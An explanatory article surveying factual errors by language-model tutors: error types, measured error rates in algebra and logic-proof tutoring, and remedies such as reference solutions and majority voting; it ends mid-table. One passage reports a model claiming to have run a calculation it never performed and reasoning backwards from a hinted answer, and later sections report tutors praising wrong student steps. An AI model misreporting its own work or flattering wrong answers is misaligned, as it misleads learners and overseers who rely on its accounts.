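# Factual errors in language-model tutors and their effects on learners

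## Language-model tutors and the errors they make

A language-model tutor is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to teach through dialogue, hints or feedback. Students use these tutors for mathematics, logic, statistics and science. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, a single prompt is now enough to build one, and products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) turned five OpenAI models into algebra tutors by giving them a problem and four sentences of instructions to ask questions and offer nudges without giving the answer.

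In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of 15-year-old students in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries said they used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The question covered chatbots in general, so the figure includes students who used plain ChatGPT for homework, with no tutoring prompt.

A tutor error, which some papers call a hallucination, is a false statement by the tutor about the subject, the problem or the student's work. The term does not cover poor teaching, which may include giving away the whole solution in the first reply. Even a patient, encouraging tutor may make errors throughout a session.

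### How a tutor produces an explanation

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given everything in the conversation so far, then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a model explains how to solve an equation, each line it writes becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next line, so an error early in the solution can carry through to the end.

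A language model develops its own methods through training on large amounts of text, without anyone programming in the rules of algebra, and these methods may differ from the ones it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what researchers found inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

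A child would learn nothing false from that explanation, but it shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did so. On harder questions, this mismatch caused problems. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and supplied intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value. A student who asks "I got 9, is that right?" is giving the same kind of hint.

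The evidence is limited because Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Newer models can also write out long reasoning before they reply, which often improves the answer. A model may well use that reasoning to substitute its answer back into the equation, but it is not guaranteed to, and the same piece-by-piece process produces both the reasoning and the reply.

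When prompting is not enough, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as transcripts of good tutoring. Fine-tuning changes what the model tends to write but does not add a way to check its output. Adak and colleagues report that training on tutoring dialogue can even make a model less accurate.

### Hand-built tutors and outside checks

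Intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of teaching software, take their hints and checks from rules that experts wrote in advance or from graphs of known solutions. For the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, a developer would write one rule for multiplying out a bracket, another for subtracting the same term from both sides, and so on. The developer would also add common student mistakes, each with its own message. A student who typed 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 would then see the message about multiplying only the first term in the bracket. *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how Andes, an early system for classical physics, used similar rules to check students' symbolic input and give step-by-step hints.

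All this took a great deal of labour, because developers had to foresee every mistake in order to write feedback for it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls this the authoring problem. Students also find unconventional solutions that no expert predicted, as Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. They describe a partial remedy that uses past students' work in place of experts. The Hint Factory, a method first used for logic proofs, merges earlier students' solutions into one graph, where each node is a state of the proof and each link is a step that some student took. The program chooses which step to suggest based on which routes succeeded. Over four semesters of proof data, it could supply a correct next step more than 80% of the time. A student whose proof reaches a state outside the graph may get no hint.

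Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTutor*, describe the older systems as "definitively correct" but tedious to create. Gupta and colleagues report that one such system was 100% accurate on their algebra problems, and argue that a language model working alone is a step backwards. The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy because the same system supplied the answer key. Still, an expert can check the feedback from hand-built rules before any student sees it, although the system has nothing specific to offer in cases the rules don't cover. A language model will nearly always produce a reply, and its false replies read much like its true ones.

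A developer can regain some of the older tutors' protection against errors by attaching a tool to the language model. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) states, "Correctness must come from outside the model." In *CircuTutor* (2026), a circuit simulator handles the physics and the language model only varies the follow-up exercises. LeanTutor, built by Patel and colleagues, uses Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model translates the student's proof into Lean one step at a time. The system marks a step correct if Lean accepts the translation and wrong if Lean reports an error. The translation is the weak point, because an error message may mean that the student made a mistake or that the model mistranslated a correct step.

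The other common support is a reference solution, a correct solution that the developer gives to the tutor along with the problem. In LeanTutor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 2024, a reference proof raised the share of proof steps that the model translated correctly from 32.9% to 56.8%, but the model still mistranslated more than two steps in five. The student may also have taken an approach that the reference solution does not contain.

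A bare prompt includes no checking step, but the check probably doesn't always have to come from outside the model. Tithi and colleagues cite work in which a second pass by GPT-4 over machine-written explanations filtered out many of the faulty ones.

### Five kinds of error in one equation

Multiplying out the equation gives 3x − 12 = 2x + 5. Subtracting 2x from both sides gives x − 12 = 5, and adding 12 gives x = 17, which makes both sides of the original equation equal 39. This problem is used here because it is easy enough for a reader to see each error in full.

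The most obvious error is a wrong final answer. Suppose a tutor expands the left side of an equation, 3(x − 4), to 3x − 4, multiplying the x by 3 but not the 4. The rest of its algebra is correct, but it arrives at x = 9. Substituting 9 into the original equation gives 15 on the left and 23 on the right, so this error is at least easy to detect.

Substituting the answer back into the equation doesn't reveal a wrong step that still leads to the right answer. Suppose the tutor reaches 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, writes "add 2x to both sides", and then prints x − 12 = 5, which is the result of *subtracting* 2x. The final answer of 17 is right, but the student has been told that adding a term to both sides removes it from one of them. On the next problem, 5x = 2x + 12, a student who follows this advice may write 7x = 12 and miss the correct answer, 4. The reviewers who read the algebra dialogues for Gupta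 and colleagues logged several cases of faulty steps leading to a correct final answer.

A tutor can also solve the wrong problem. If it misreads the bracket as (x + 4), it gets 3x + 12 = 2x + 5 and then x = −7 without making an algebra mistake. An attached calculator might well confirm the result, because the tutor would give it the misread equation. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found such mix-ups in feedback on statistics exams, including a regression variable that the model put on the wrong scale.

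Tutors can also misjudge the student's own work in two ways. Suppose a student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 first divides both sides by 3 to get x − 4 = (2x + 5)/3, which is valid and leads to x = 17. If the tutor replies, "Not quite, you need to multiply out the bracket first," it has called a valid but unexpected step wrong, which is over-rejection. If another student writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and the tutor replies, "Great, now collect the x terms," it has accepted a wrong step as valid, which is over-validation. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests language-model tutors, counts a mistake as missed if the tutor ignores it, accepts it or builds further reasoning on it, and gives no credit for a vague request to go through the steps again. Over-rejection can have trivial causes. In the algebra dialogues, some models made errors over differences as small as √4 in place of 2.

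A tutor can solve a problem correctly but explain the underlying concept incorrectly. For example, a tutor solves an equation by the right steps and gets 17, and the student asks why 2x can be subtracted from both sides. The tutor replies that the step is safe because x is positive, and that a negative x would reverse the relation. This confuses equations with inequalities, where multiplying or dividing by a negative number does reverse the sign. Subtracting the same quantity from both sides of an equation keeps them equal, whatever the quantity's sign. The student may carry this misconception into the next chapter despite having the right answer to this problem.

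These kinds of error overlap. Writing 3(x − 4) as 3x − 4 is a wrong step that also leads to a wrong answer, and a tutor that defends it gives a wrong account of how brackets work. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) sorts the mistakes in model-written mathematics differently, into errors of calculation, concept, reasoning and modelling, misreadings of the question, and a few smaller classes. That scheme is for models that solve problems alone, so it has no separate class for misjudging a student. The choice of scheme affects what an evaluation can find. A score based only on final answers would catch x = 9 and x = −7, but it would pass the tutor that wrote "add 2x" and the one that confused equations with inequalities.

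### Why learners are badly placed to catch them

To check an explanation, learners need the knowledge they are trying to acquire. A student can only see that "add 2x" should read "subtract 2x" if they know what adding 2x does to each side, and a student who knew that would hardly need the explanation. Over-rejection, in which the tutor rejects a valid step, is even harder on learners because they have to trust their own algebra over the tutor's at the stage when they have the least reason to.

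Students can learn to check an answer by substituting it back into the equation well before they master the algebra, and a textbook or a classmate can settle many doubts. But checking takes effort, and students must first suspect an error, which a wrong reply gives them little reason to do. Dange and colleagues warn that students may accept incorrect answers unchecked when the explanation is fluent and confident. Two of the four researchers list the company behind the aiPlato tutoring platform as an affiliation, and their paper presents that platform as a remedy. Students may also not be in the habit of checking. In the OECD data, fewer than half of 15-year-olds reported both checking the credibility of sources and trusting scientific evidence over common sense, though those questions concerned information in general, not a tutor's replies.

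Gupta and colleagues predict that a student will at best recognise the tutor's mistake and rightly trust the tutor less, and at worst come away with a misconception that hampers later learning. Adults played the students in their study, partly to avoid exposing real students to wrong guidance, so both outcomes remain predictions.

Testing such predictions requires measuring learners, and two common measures can give different results. Practice performance is how well learners do on problems while the tutor is available. Learning gain is how much a learner's score rises between a test before tutoring and a test after it. A student who copies x − 12 = 5 and then x = 17 has perfect practice performance on this equation, but may still add 2x in the wrong place on a test the following week. Evidence about learners is scarcer than evidence about tutors' replies. Of the 88 studies that Adak and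 colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task.

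## How often algebra tutoring dialogues contain an error

Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, first on solving college-algebra problems alone and then on tutoring a person through them. OpenAI released the models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced them, so their error rates are out of date. The study is still useful because it counted errors in whole conversations as well as in final answers, and the two counts differed widely.

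### The same models as solvers and as tutors

The problems came from Apprentice Tutors, an intelligent tutoring system that covers topics such as radicals, factoring and logarithmic equations. The researchers used it to generate five problems of each of 22 types, 110 in all, along with the correct answers. They told each model to work step by step and then give a final answer. GPT-4 compared this answer with the tutoring system's, and human reviewers checked the comparisons. The reviewers found 25 incorrect comparisons, including cases where the two answers differed only in form, such as 2/4 and 0.5.

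On average, the models reached the right final answer on 85.5% of the problems. GPT-4o did best, with 107 of 110, and GPT-4 did worst, with 83. The steps did not count toward this score.

For the tutoring test, evaluators pasted a problem into ChatGPT with the short tutoring prompt and then played the student, answering the model's questions and following its hints. Each model tutored on the same 30 problems, which gave 150 dialogues. Two reviewers independently read every dialogue, noted any mistakes in the model's replies, and marked the whole dialogue incorrect if they found even one.

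The models reached the right final answer in 133 of the 150 dialogues (reported as 88.6%). The two reviewers rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, but on average found only 56.6% fully correct.

| Model | Right final answer, solving alone (110 problems) | Right final answer, tutoring (30 dialogues) | High quality (average of both reviewers) | Fully correct, reviewer 1 | Fully correct, reviewer 2 |
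|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.8% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% |

(The paper prints 74.5% for GPT-4 solving alone, but 83 out of 110 is 75.5%.)

An average of 56.6% means about 85 dialogues were free of error. Since 133 ended in the right answer, roughly 48 dialogues, almost a third of the total, reached it after the tutor had said something false. An evaluation based on final answers would have missed the errors in those dialogues.

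The high quality ratings are compatible with this because none of the five criteria covered whether the mathematics was right. Reviewers gave one to four points each for clarity, feedback, how well the support matched the student's needs, problem-solving strategies, and encouragement. A total above 10 out of 20 counted as high quality, so a tutor rated "fair" on four criteria and "good" on the fifth would pass.

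Language models also do well on teaching manner in other comparisons. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models of GPT-4's generation replied to the same student mistakes. On average, the larger models were rated close to the experts, and the novices well below them. The models' replies were longer and more polite than the experts', though more polite replies tended to get lower ratings.

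### How far the reviewers agreed and what they found

Gupta and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They report 0.85 for quality and 0.82 for correctness. The correctness figure doesn't fit their own counts. For o1-preview alone, one reviewer marked 22 dialogues fully correct and the other marked 15. Across the five models, the reviewers must have disagreed on at least 18 dialogues, which limits kappa to about 0.76.

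That is still decent agreement, and both reviewers judged between 55% and 58% of all dialogues fully correct. The ranking of the models is much less certain. One reviewer placed o1-preview first, and the other placed it behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model had only 30 dialogues, so a single dialogue changes its score by 3.3 percentage points. Only GPT-4o ranked near the top for both reviewers.

The reviewers also counted recurring faults. In six cases, the final answer was right despite faulty steps. In four, the tutor reached a wrong conclusion and rejected the student's correct answer, and in three it flagged a correct step as wrong. Some of these disputes had no mathematical content. For example, a tutor might reject √4 + √3 because the expected answer was √3 + √4, or because the answer lacked formatting tags.

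The tally also included teaching failures that involved no false statement. Four times, an evaluator used a series of yes/no questions to get the answer from a tutor that had instructions to withhold it. On factoring problems, the tutors tended to go over basic multiplication when the task called for a specific technique.

About 65 dialogues failed the correctness check, but the tally includes only 13 logged observations that involve a false step or a false judgement. The paper therefore doesn't show whether most of the errors were dropped minus signs or false explanations of what a logarithm is, which would affect a learner very differently.

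### From whole dialogues to single replies

Even a low error rate per reply can leave a large share of dialogues with an error, because every reply is another chance to make one. Suppose a dialogue contains ten tutor replies, each with the same independent chance *e* of containing an error. The chance that all ten are error-free is (1 − *e*)¹⁰. If 56.6% of dialogues are error-free, 1 − *e* is the tenth root of 0.566, or about 0.945. The tutor would then make an error in only about 5.5% of its replies but in 43.4% of its dialogues.

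Under the same assumptions, GPT-4o, which had 75% of its dialogues fully correct, would make an error in about 2.8% of replies, and GPT-4 would make one in about 7.3%.

The assumptions of ten replies per dialogue and independent errors are both illustrative. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many replies a dialogue contained. The implied error rate per reply would be 10.8% with five replies and 2.8% with twenty. Independence is doubtful because some problems are harder than others and because a model builds each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes, so errors probably cluster in certain dialogues. Clustering would make the true rate per reply higher than 5.5%, since each failed dialogue would contain more errors. The lowest rate compatible with ten replies is 4.3%, which would require exactly one error in every failed dialogue.

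The all-or-nothing rule also fails a dialogue whether the tutor corrects a slip in its next reply or defends a misconception to the end. A more lenient rule would very likely have produced a higher figure from the 150 algebra dialogues. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), who ran more than 5,000 dialogues between small open models and simulated students in *MisconceptDialogue*, recommend evaluating tutors with several criteria and several judges. The case for the strict rule is that a beginner can't tell which of ten replies is false.

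It is hard to say how the result would change with real students. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth let the models refine their answers, which may explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 77.3% alone to 90.0% as a tutor. GPT-4o and o1-mini, however, had slightly lower final-answer accuracy as tutors than alone. An evaluator who knows some algebra can correct a model's mistakes, but a struggling student often can't. If such corrections helped, the study overstates how accurate the tutors would be with such students. Real students also send half-finished steps and confused questions that an evaluator playing a student may never think of, and the study has no data on how the models would handle them.

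### Early ChatGPT hints and majority voting

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, measured how error-prone the first widely used chatbot was and how much a simple remedy helped. They gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 about 75 algebra and statistics problems from open textbooks, with no tutoring prompt, and kept each worked solution as a possible hint. Six undergraduates who worked on tutoring content then checked the answers and the steps.

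On average, 32% of the hints failed. The rate was 25% in elementary algebra, 47% in intermediate algebra, 27% in college algebra and 29% in statistics. Every faulty hint had both wrong steps and a wrong answer, so checking the answers alone would have caught them all. In the later algebra dialogues, the same check would have missed about 48 failures. The format probably accounts for much of the difference. In a worked solution, each step builds on the last, so a mistake usually carries through to the final answer. In a dialogue, the tutor also comments on the student's steps and answers side questions, and mistakes there may not affect the final answer.

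As a remedy, the researchers used a majority vote, known as self-consistency. They generated ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and took the answer of the largest group, choosing at random if there was a tie. For the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, if six solutions ended in x = 17, two in x = 9 and two in other values, the vote would select 17, and the tutor could show one of those six solutions.

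With voting, the error rate fell to 0% in elementary algebra and 2% in both intermediate and college algebra. In statistics it fell only to 13%, or about three of the 24 problems. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but if seven of the ten solutions make the same mistake with the bracket and end in x = 9, the vote selects 9. The statistics result suggests that ChatGPT repeated the same wrong answer more often in that subject. Pardos and Bhandari don't investigate why, but the problems concerned independent and mutually exclusive events, which are easy to confuse, and that confusion could plausibly produce the same error every time.

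Majority voting is also harder to apply to a conversation than to a worked solution. A program can count how many solutions reach the same answer, but a comment on a student's reasoning or a reply such as "What could you do to both sides?" has no final answer to count. A tutor could still settle the problem's answer by a vote before the session and use it as a reference, which would reduce errors in the final answer more than errors in the steps.

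Pardos and Bhandari also ran a trial with 274 online workers. Scores rose by 17 percentage points among those who saw ChatGPT's hints and by 11.6 points among those who saw hints from human tutors, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had removed the faulty hints beforehand, so the trial does not show how wrong hints affect learners.

### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

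GPT-4 solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2025 algebra study, and o1-preview solved clearly fewer than the older GPT-4o. Gupta and colleagues concluded that performance could "no longer be expected to improve with each new model release". Progress in later models has made that doubt outdated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. College algebra is far easier, so today's leading models would very likely solve nearly all of the 110 problems, although there seems to be no published rerun of the study.

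A model's skill at solving problems isn't enough to predict how often it errs as a tutor, and newer tests of tutoring measure different things. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses an automatic judge instructed to fail a reply for any factual problem, including an invented detail about the task or the student's solution. Other tests measure whether the tutor noticed the student's mistake.

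The five models in the algebra study all came from OpenAI. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports a July test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. Each model wrote the tutor's next reply in conversations where a student had made a mathematical mistake. According to an automatic judge, the replies recognised that there was a mistake in 91.5% (Claude) to 100% (Gemini) of cases and showed where it was in 72.5% to 78%.

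The lower figures are not error rates, because a reply can fail to locate a mistake by being vague, and a good tutor may be vague on purpose so that the student looks for the mistake. The higher figures are also limited, because the conversations were about student errors. A tutor that told every student to check their work again would do well at recognising mistakes, and this kind of test can't measure how often it would reject correct work. None of the four models was its company's most powerful.

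A study with real pupils found a far lower error rate than the algebra study. In May and June 2025, Google's LearnLM, a model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, a mathematics platform that British schools use. Human tutors approved or changed each draft before sending it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports five factual errors, about 0.1% of the drafts. At that rate, nearly 99% of ten-reply conversations would contain no error.

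LearnLM's prompt included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so the model seldom had to work out the mathematics or the diagnosis itself. The error count may also be too low, because the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, not in those they had approved unchanged. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher to approach the 5.5% implied by the algebra dialogues. The prompt, the subject matter and the newer model could each explain part of the gap.

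### Consistency and visual errors

A tutor repeatedly meets the same kinds of question, so it needs to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests this consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four variants right across repeated attempts, they passed an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

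These models could answer correctly, but not consistently. The top five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. As in the dialogues, a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up when every attempt has to succeed. The gap between the one-success score and the consistency score was far wider in weaker models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all passed at least 98.5% of families when one success was enough, but the lowest consistency score was 18.6%. This matters for tutoring because a company that serves millions of students has a reason to choose a smaller and cheaper model.

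Models would probably fail less often on a student's everyday questions than on the benchmark, so it does not give a typical error rate. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts during May and June 2026, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. They also tested single answers, with no tutoring.

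Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 questions included an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. More time to reason helped the models much less with images than with text.

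Neither of the older studies would have detected errors in reading images. Pardos and Bhandari excluded every problem with a figure because ChatGPT could not yet read one, and the algebra evaluators used typed problems. Students now photograph graphs, geometry diagrams and pages of handwriting. A tutor that misreads which angle is labelled 40° can give a wrong answer even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

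Majority voting may not help much with such errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, classified 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause and traced 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. If different models misread a picture in the same way, a single model will probably repeat the misreading across ten attempts.

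## How tutors misjudge students' steps in logic proofs

The reviewers of the algebra dialogues logged seven cases in which a tutor rejected a student's correct answer or step, too few to estimate a rate. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such misjudgements directly in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*. They used propositional logic, where a program can check whether a step is valid, so they didn't need a human marker or another language model to judge the steps.

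### One step in a proof

A propositional proof starts from premises, which are statements assumed to be true, and reaches a conclusion by applying one inference rule at a time. Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and the student has to prove C. The shortest proof has two steps. The student derives B from the first and third premises, then derives C from B and the second premise.

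In the study, the tutor saw an unfinished proof and one proposed next step, with the rule the student had cited and the student's reasoning. The 516 distinct unfinished proofs came from 32 problems in a logic tutoring system that undergraduates at a large US university used in spring 2023. Because the system had not recorded the students' reasoning, language models played the students. Each model tried to write the best next step for every proof, so the wrong steps were the models' own mistakes rather than planted ones.

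To establish which steps were valid, the researchers built a graph for each problem, like the Hint Factory's but with links based on the rules of logic rather than on earlier students' steps. A program starts from the premises, applies every rule wherever it fits and adds each resulting state of the proof to the graph. Each link records the rule and the earlier statements that justify the step. The program then searches the graph for the shortest route from each state to the conclusion.

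The graph gives every step one of three labels. A step is optimal if it is valid and brings the proof one step closer to the conclusion, as deriving B does in the example. Deriving "if not B then not A" is a valid alternative, because it means the same as the first premise but leaves the proof two steps from C. Deriving "if C then B" is incorrect, because a conditional can't simply be reversed. A step is also incorrect if the statement follows but the student cited the wrong rule or the wrong earlier statements.

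Yasir and colleagues describe the graph as exhaustive, but some rules can produce infinitely many statements. From A, for example, the rule of addition gives "A or D" for any statement D. A finite graph must omit some of these, and a valid step missing from the graph would count as incorrect. This probably affects few steps, since the omitted ones would rarely help a model reach the conclusion.

### What the seven models accepted and rejected

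Yasir and colleagues report how often tutors reject valid alternative steps (over-rejection) and how often they accept incorrect ones (over-validation). A student who is told that "if not B then not A" is wrong may abandon a sound line of reasoning and stop using a valid rule. If a tutor accepts "if C then B", the student may go on reversing conditionals, a classic fallacy. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of chatbots set up by teachers, lists these two faults as "false error" and "missed error". Its example of a false error is a bot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

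The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in three tutor roles. The Peer received the correct next statement but not its justification. The Teacher also received the rule and the earlier statements behind it. The Judge received everything the Teacher had, plus the Peer's feedback to review. Testing every model in each role on 516 states produced 10,836 pairs of a student's step and a tutor's feedback.

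The table below gives an F1 score for each label. For the label "incorrect", precision is the share of the steps the tutor called incorrect that really were, and recall is the share of the incorrect steps that the tutor caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2pr/(p + r), which is low if either is low. If a tutor calls 20 steps incorrect, but only 10 of them are, and it misses 90 other incorrect steps, its precision is 50%, its recall is 10% and its F1 is about 17%.

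| Model | F1, optimal | F1, valid alternative | F1, incorrect | Over-rejection | Over-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 49–57% | 40–42% | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 99% | 45–55% | 38–40% | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 70–73% | 4–9% | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 74–76% | 9–19% | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 42–58% | 7–12% | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral Large | 95% | 47–58% | 9–15% | 26.3% | 54.4% |
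| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 0–17% | 45–55% | 91.1% | 6.5% |

(The ranges cover the three conditions.)

The scores of 94% to 99% on optimal steps are less impressive because the prompt contained the optimal next step in all three conditions. A tutor could recognise an optimal step by comparing the student's statement with the one in the prompt.

When a student's step differed from the expert's, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted about 70% of the incorrect steps, while Llama rejected 91% of the valid alternatives. Llama's F1 on incorrect steps was relatively good because it rejected almost every step that didn't match.

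Comparing the two error rates helps to separate a tutor's strictness from its ability to tell valid steps from incorrect ones. If each tutor rejected every incorrect step it did not accept, Llama rejected about 94% of incorrect steps and 91% of valid alternatives, so its rejections gave students almost no information about whether a step was wrong. Gemini rejected 29% of incorrect steps and 13% of valid alternatives. GPT-4.1 had the widest gap, rejecting 71% of incorrect steps, but it still rejected 39% of valid alternatives.

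Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Qwen accepted 28% of incorrect steps, so it presumably rejected most of the others, yet its F1 on incorrect steps was at most 12%. Both figures can be right only if more than nine in ten of the steps it called incorrect were valid. Qwen would then need to have judged well over ten times as many valid alternatives as incorrect steps, but the paper counts 816 valid alternatives and 1,619 incorrect steps across all seven models. The paper also marks Llama's results as based on fewer than 50 cases. The contrast between Gemini and Llama is probably wide enough to hold despite these problems, but the individual percentages are less certain than reporting them with decimals implies.

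### A wrong step and the praise it received

In one of the paper's examples, the premises are "not (not-G and B)" and "if G then D". The simulated student wrote "G and B" as the next step and cited double negation, the rule that two negations in a row cancel out.

The rule doesn't apply here because the two "nots" are not in a row. The outer one covers the whole bracket, while the inner one covers only G. To see that the result is also false, let G stand for "Grace is home" and B for "Ben is home". The first premise rules out only the situation in which Grace is out and Ben is home. The student concludes that both are home, but the house could also be empty, which would make both premises true and "G and B" false.

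The correct conclusion is "G or not-B", meaning that Grace is home or Ben is out, because De Morgan's law turns a negated "and" into an "or" between the negated parts. The Peer's prompt included this statement in the form "not-not-G or not-B", but the Peer still replied, "Great job applying double negation here!" and encouraged the student to build on the new statements. The student would learn that a "not" in front of a bracket can cancel a "not" inside it and leave the "and" unchanged. The closest mistake in algebra is multiplying only the first term in a bracket.

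The Judge then reviewed this feedback with access to the full expert step. Its response described the student's step as a good attempt and suggested trying De Morgan's law before double negation. That advice contains nothing false, since double negation does apply afterwards, turning "not-not-G" into G. But it omits that "G and B" is wrong, so a student could read it as a tip about the order of the steps.

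The prompts probably encouraged some of the praise, since they instructed every tutor to acknowledge what the student had done correctly before addressing errors, and to write only two or three sentences. But they can't fully explain the error rates, because each tutor also gave its verdict in a separate field that didn't require praise. Two of the researchers also rated 100 replies from each condition. The replies scored lowest on identifying the error and on giving guidance the student could act on.

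### What the expert's step added

The choice of model explained more than 95% of the variation in how well the tutors classified steps, while the condition (Peer, Teacher or Judge) explained less than 1%. Gemini's F1 score on incorrect steps was 9% as Peer, 4% as Teacher and 8% as Judge. The extra information seems to have made Qwen worse at classifying valid alternatives, as its F1 score on them fell from 58% as Peer to 42% as Teacher.

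A likely reason is that the tutors checked whether students' steps matched the expert's instead of using the expert's step to help them reason. The Teacher and Judge identified errors better than the Peer, but they often steered students with a valid alternative back towards the expert's step. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a clearer example of this dependence in physics grading. Models given a deliberately false reference solution awarded some correct answers almost no marks because they differed from it, though the models could still rank better answers above worse ones fairly well.

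Every tutor in the experiment, even the Peer, had the correct next statement, so the finding about information covers only the effect of adding a justification to that answer, which made little difference. The experiment can't show what difference the answer itself made.

Giving the tutor extra information had a large effect on what the simulated students did next. *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with the same 516 states and seven models, measured how often the student's step was optimal before and after feedback. For GPT-4.1, the share of optimal steps rose from 21% to 43% when the tutor knew only the next statement. It reached 61% when the tutor had the full derivation, and 75% when a reviewer checked the first tutor's feedback against that derivation.

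These gains may not reflect better diagnosis. Human raters in the companion study found that tutors with the full derivation often revealed the answer, which a simulated student can copy. The raters also saw tutors approve correct statements that students had reached by faulty logic. The student's next step would count as a success even though the faulty logic remained.

Review helped weak tutors and slightly hurt strong ones. Compared with feedback from a tutor that had the full derivation, reviewed feedback raised the share of optimal steps by about 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and o3 but lowered it by 4 to 6 points for Gemini and DeepSeek. The raters found that when a reviewer overrode already reliable feedback, the new version tended to be more abstract and harder to act on.

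In both studies the reviewer was the same model as the tutor with a different prompt, so it was probably prone to many of the same mistakes. It also read the tutor's feedback before judging the step. In the later study, when the Peer had missed an error, the Judge often missed it too. Yasir and colleagues suggest using a different model as the reviewer, or having the reviewer evaluate the step independently, but they tested neither.

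### Locating an error with the solution in view

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) made the missing comparison, with and without a known solution, for mathematics in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. They gave six models step-by-step solutions that each contained a mistake and asked for the number of the first wrong step. One set had 1,002 attempts at grade-school word problems, and the other had 2,077 solutions to more advanced problems. Random guessing would find the first wrong step 18.3% of the time in the easier set and 9.5% in the harder one.

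Each model worked under three conditions: with only the problem and the faulty solution, with a reference solution as well, and with a corrected version of the student's own solution. The model first produced the corrected version by rewriting the reference solution to follow the student's approach, changing only what was necessary.

| Model | Easier set: no solution | Easier set: reference | Easier set: corrected | Harder set: no solution | Harder set: reference | Harder set: corrected |
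|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
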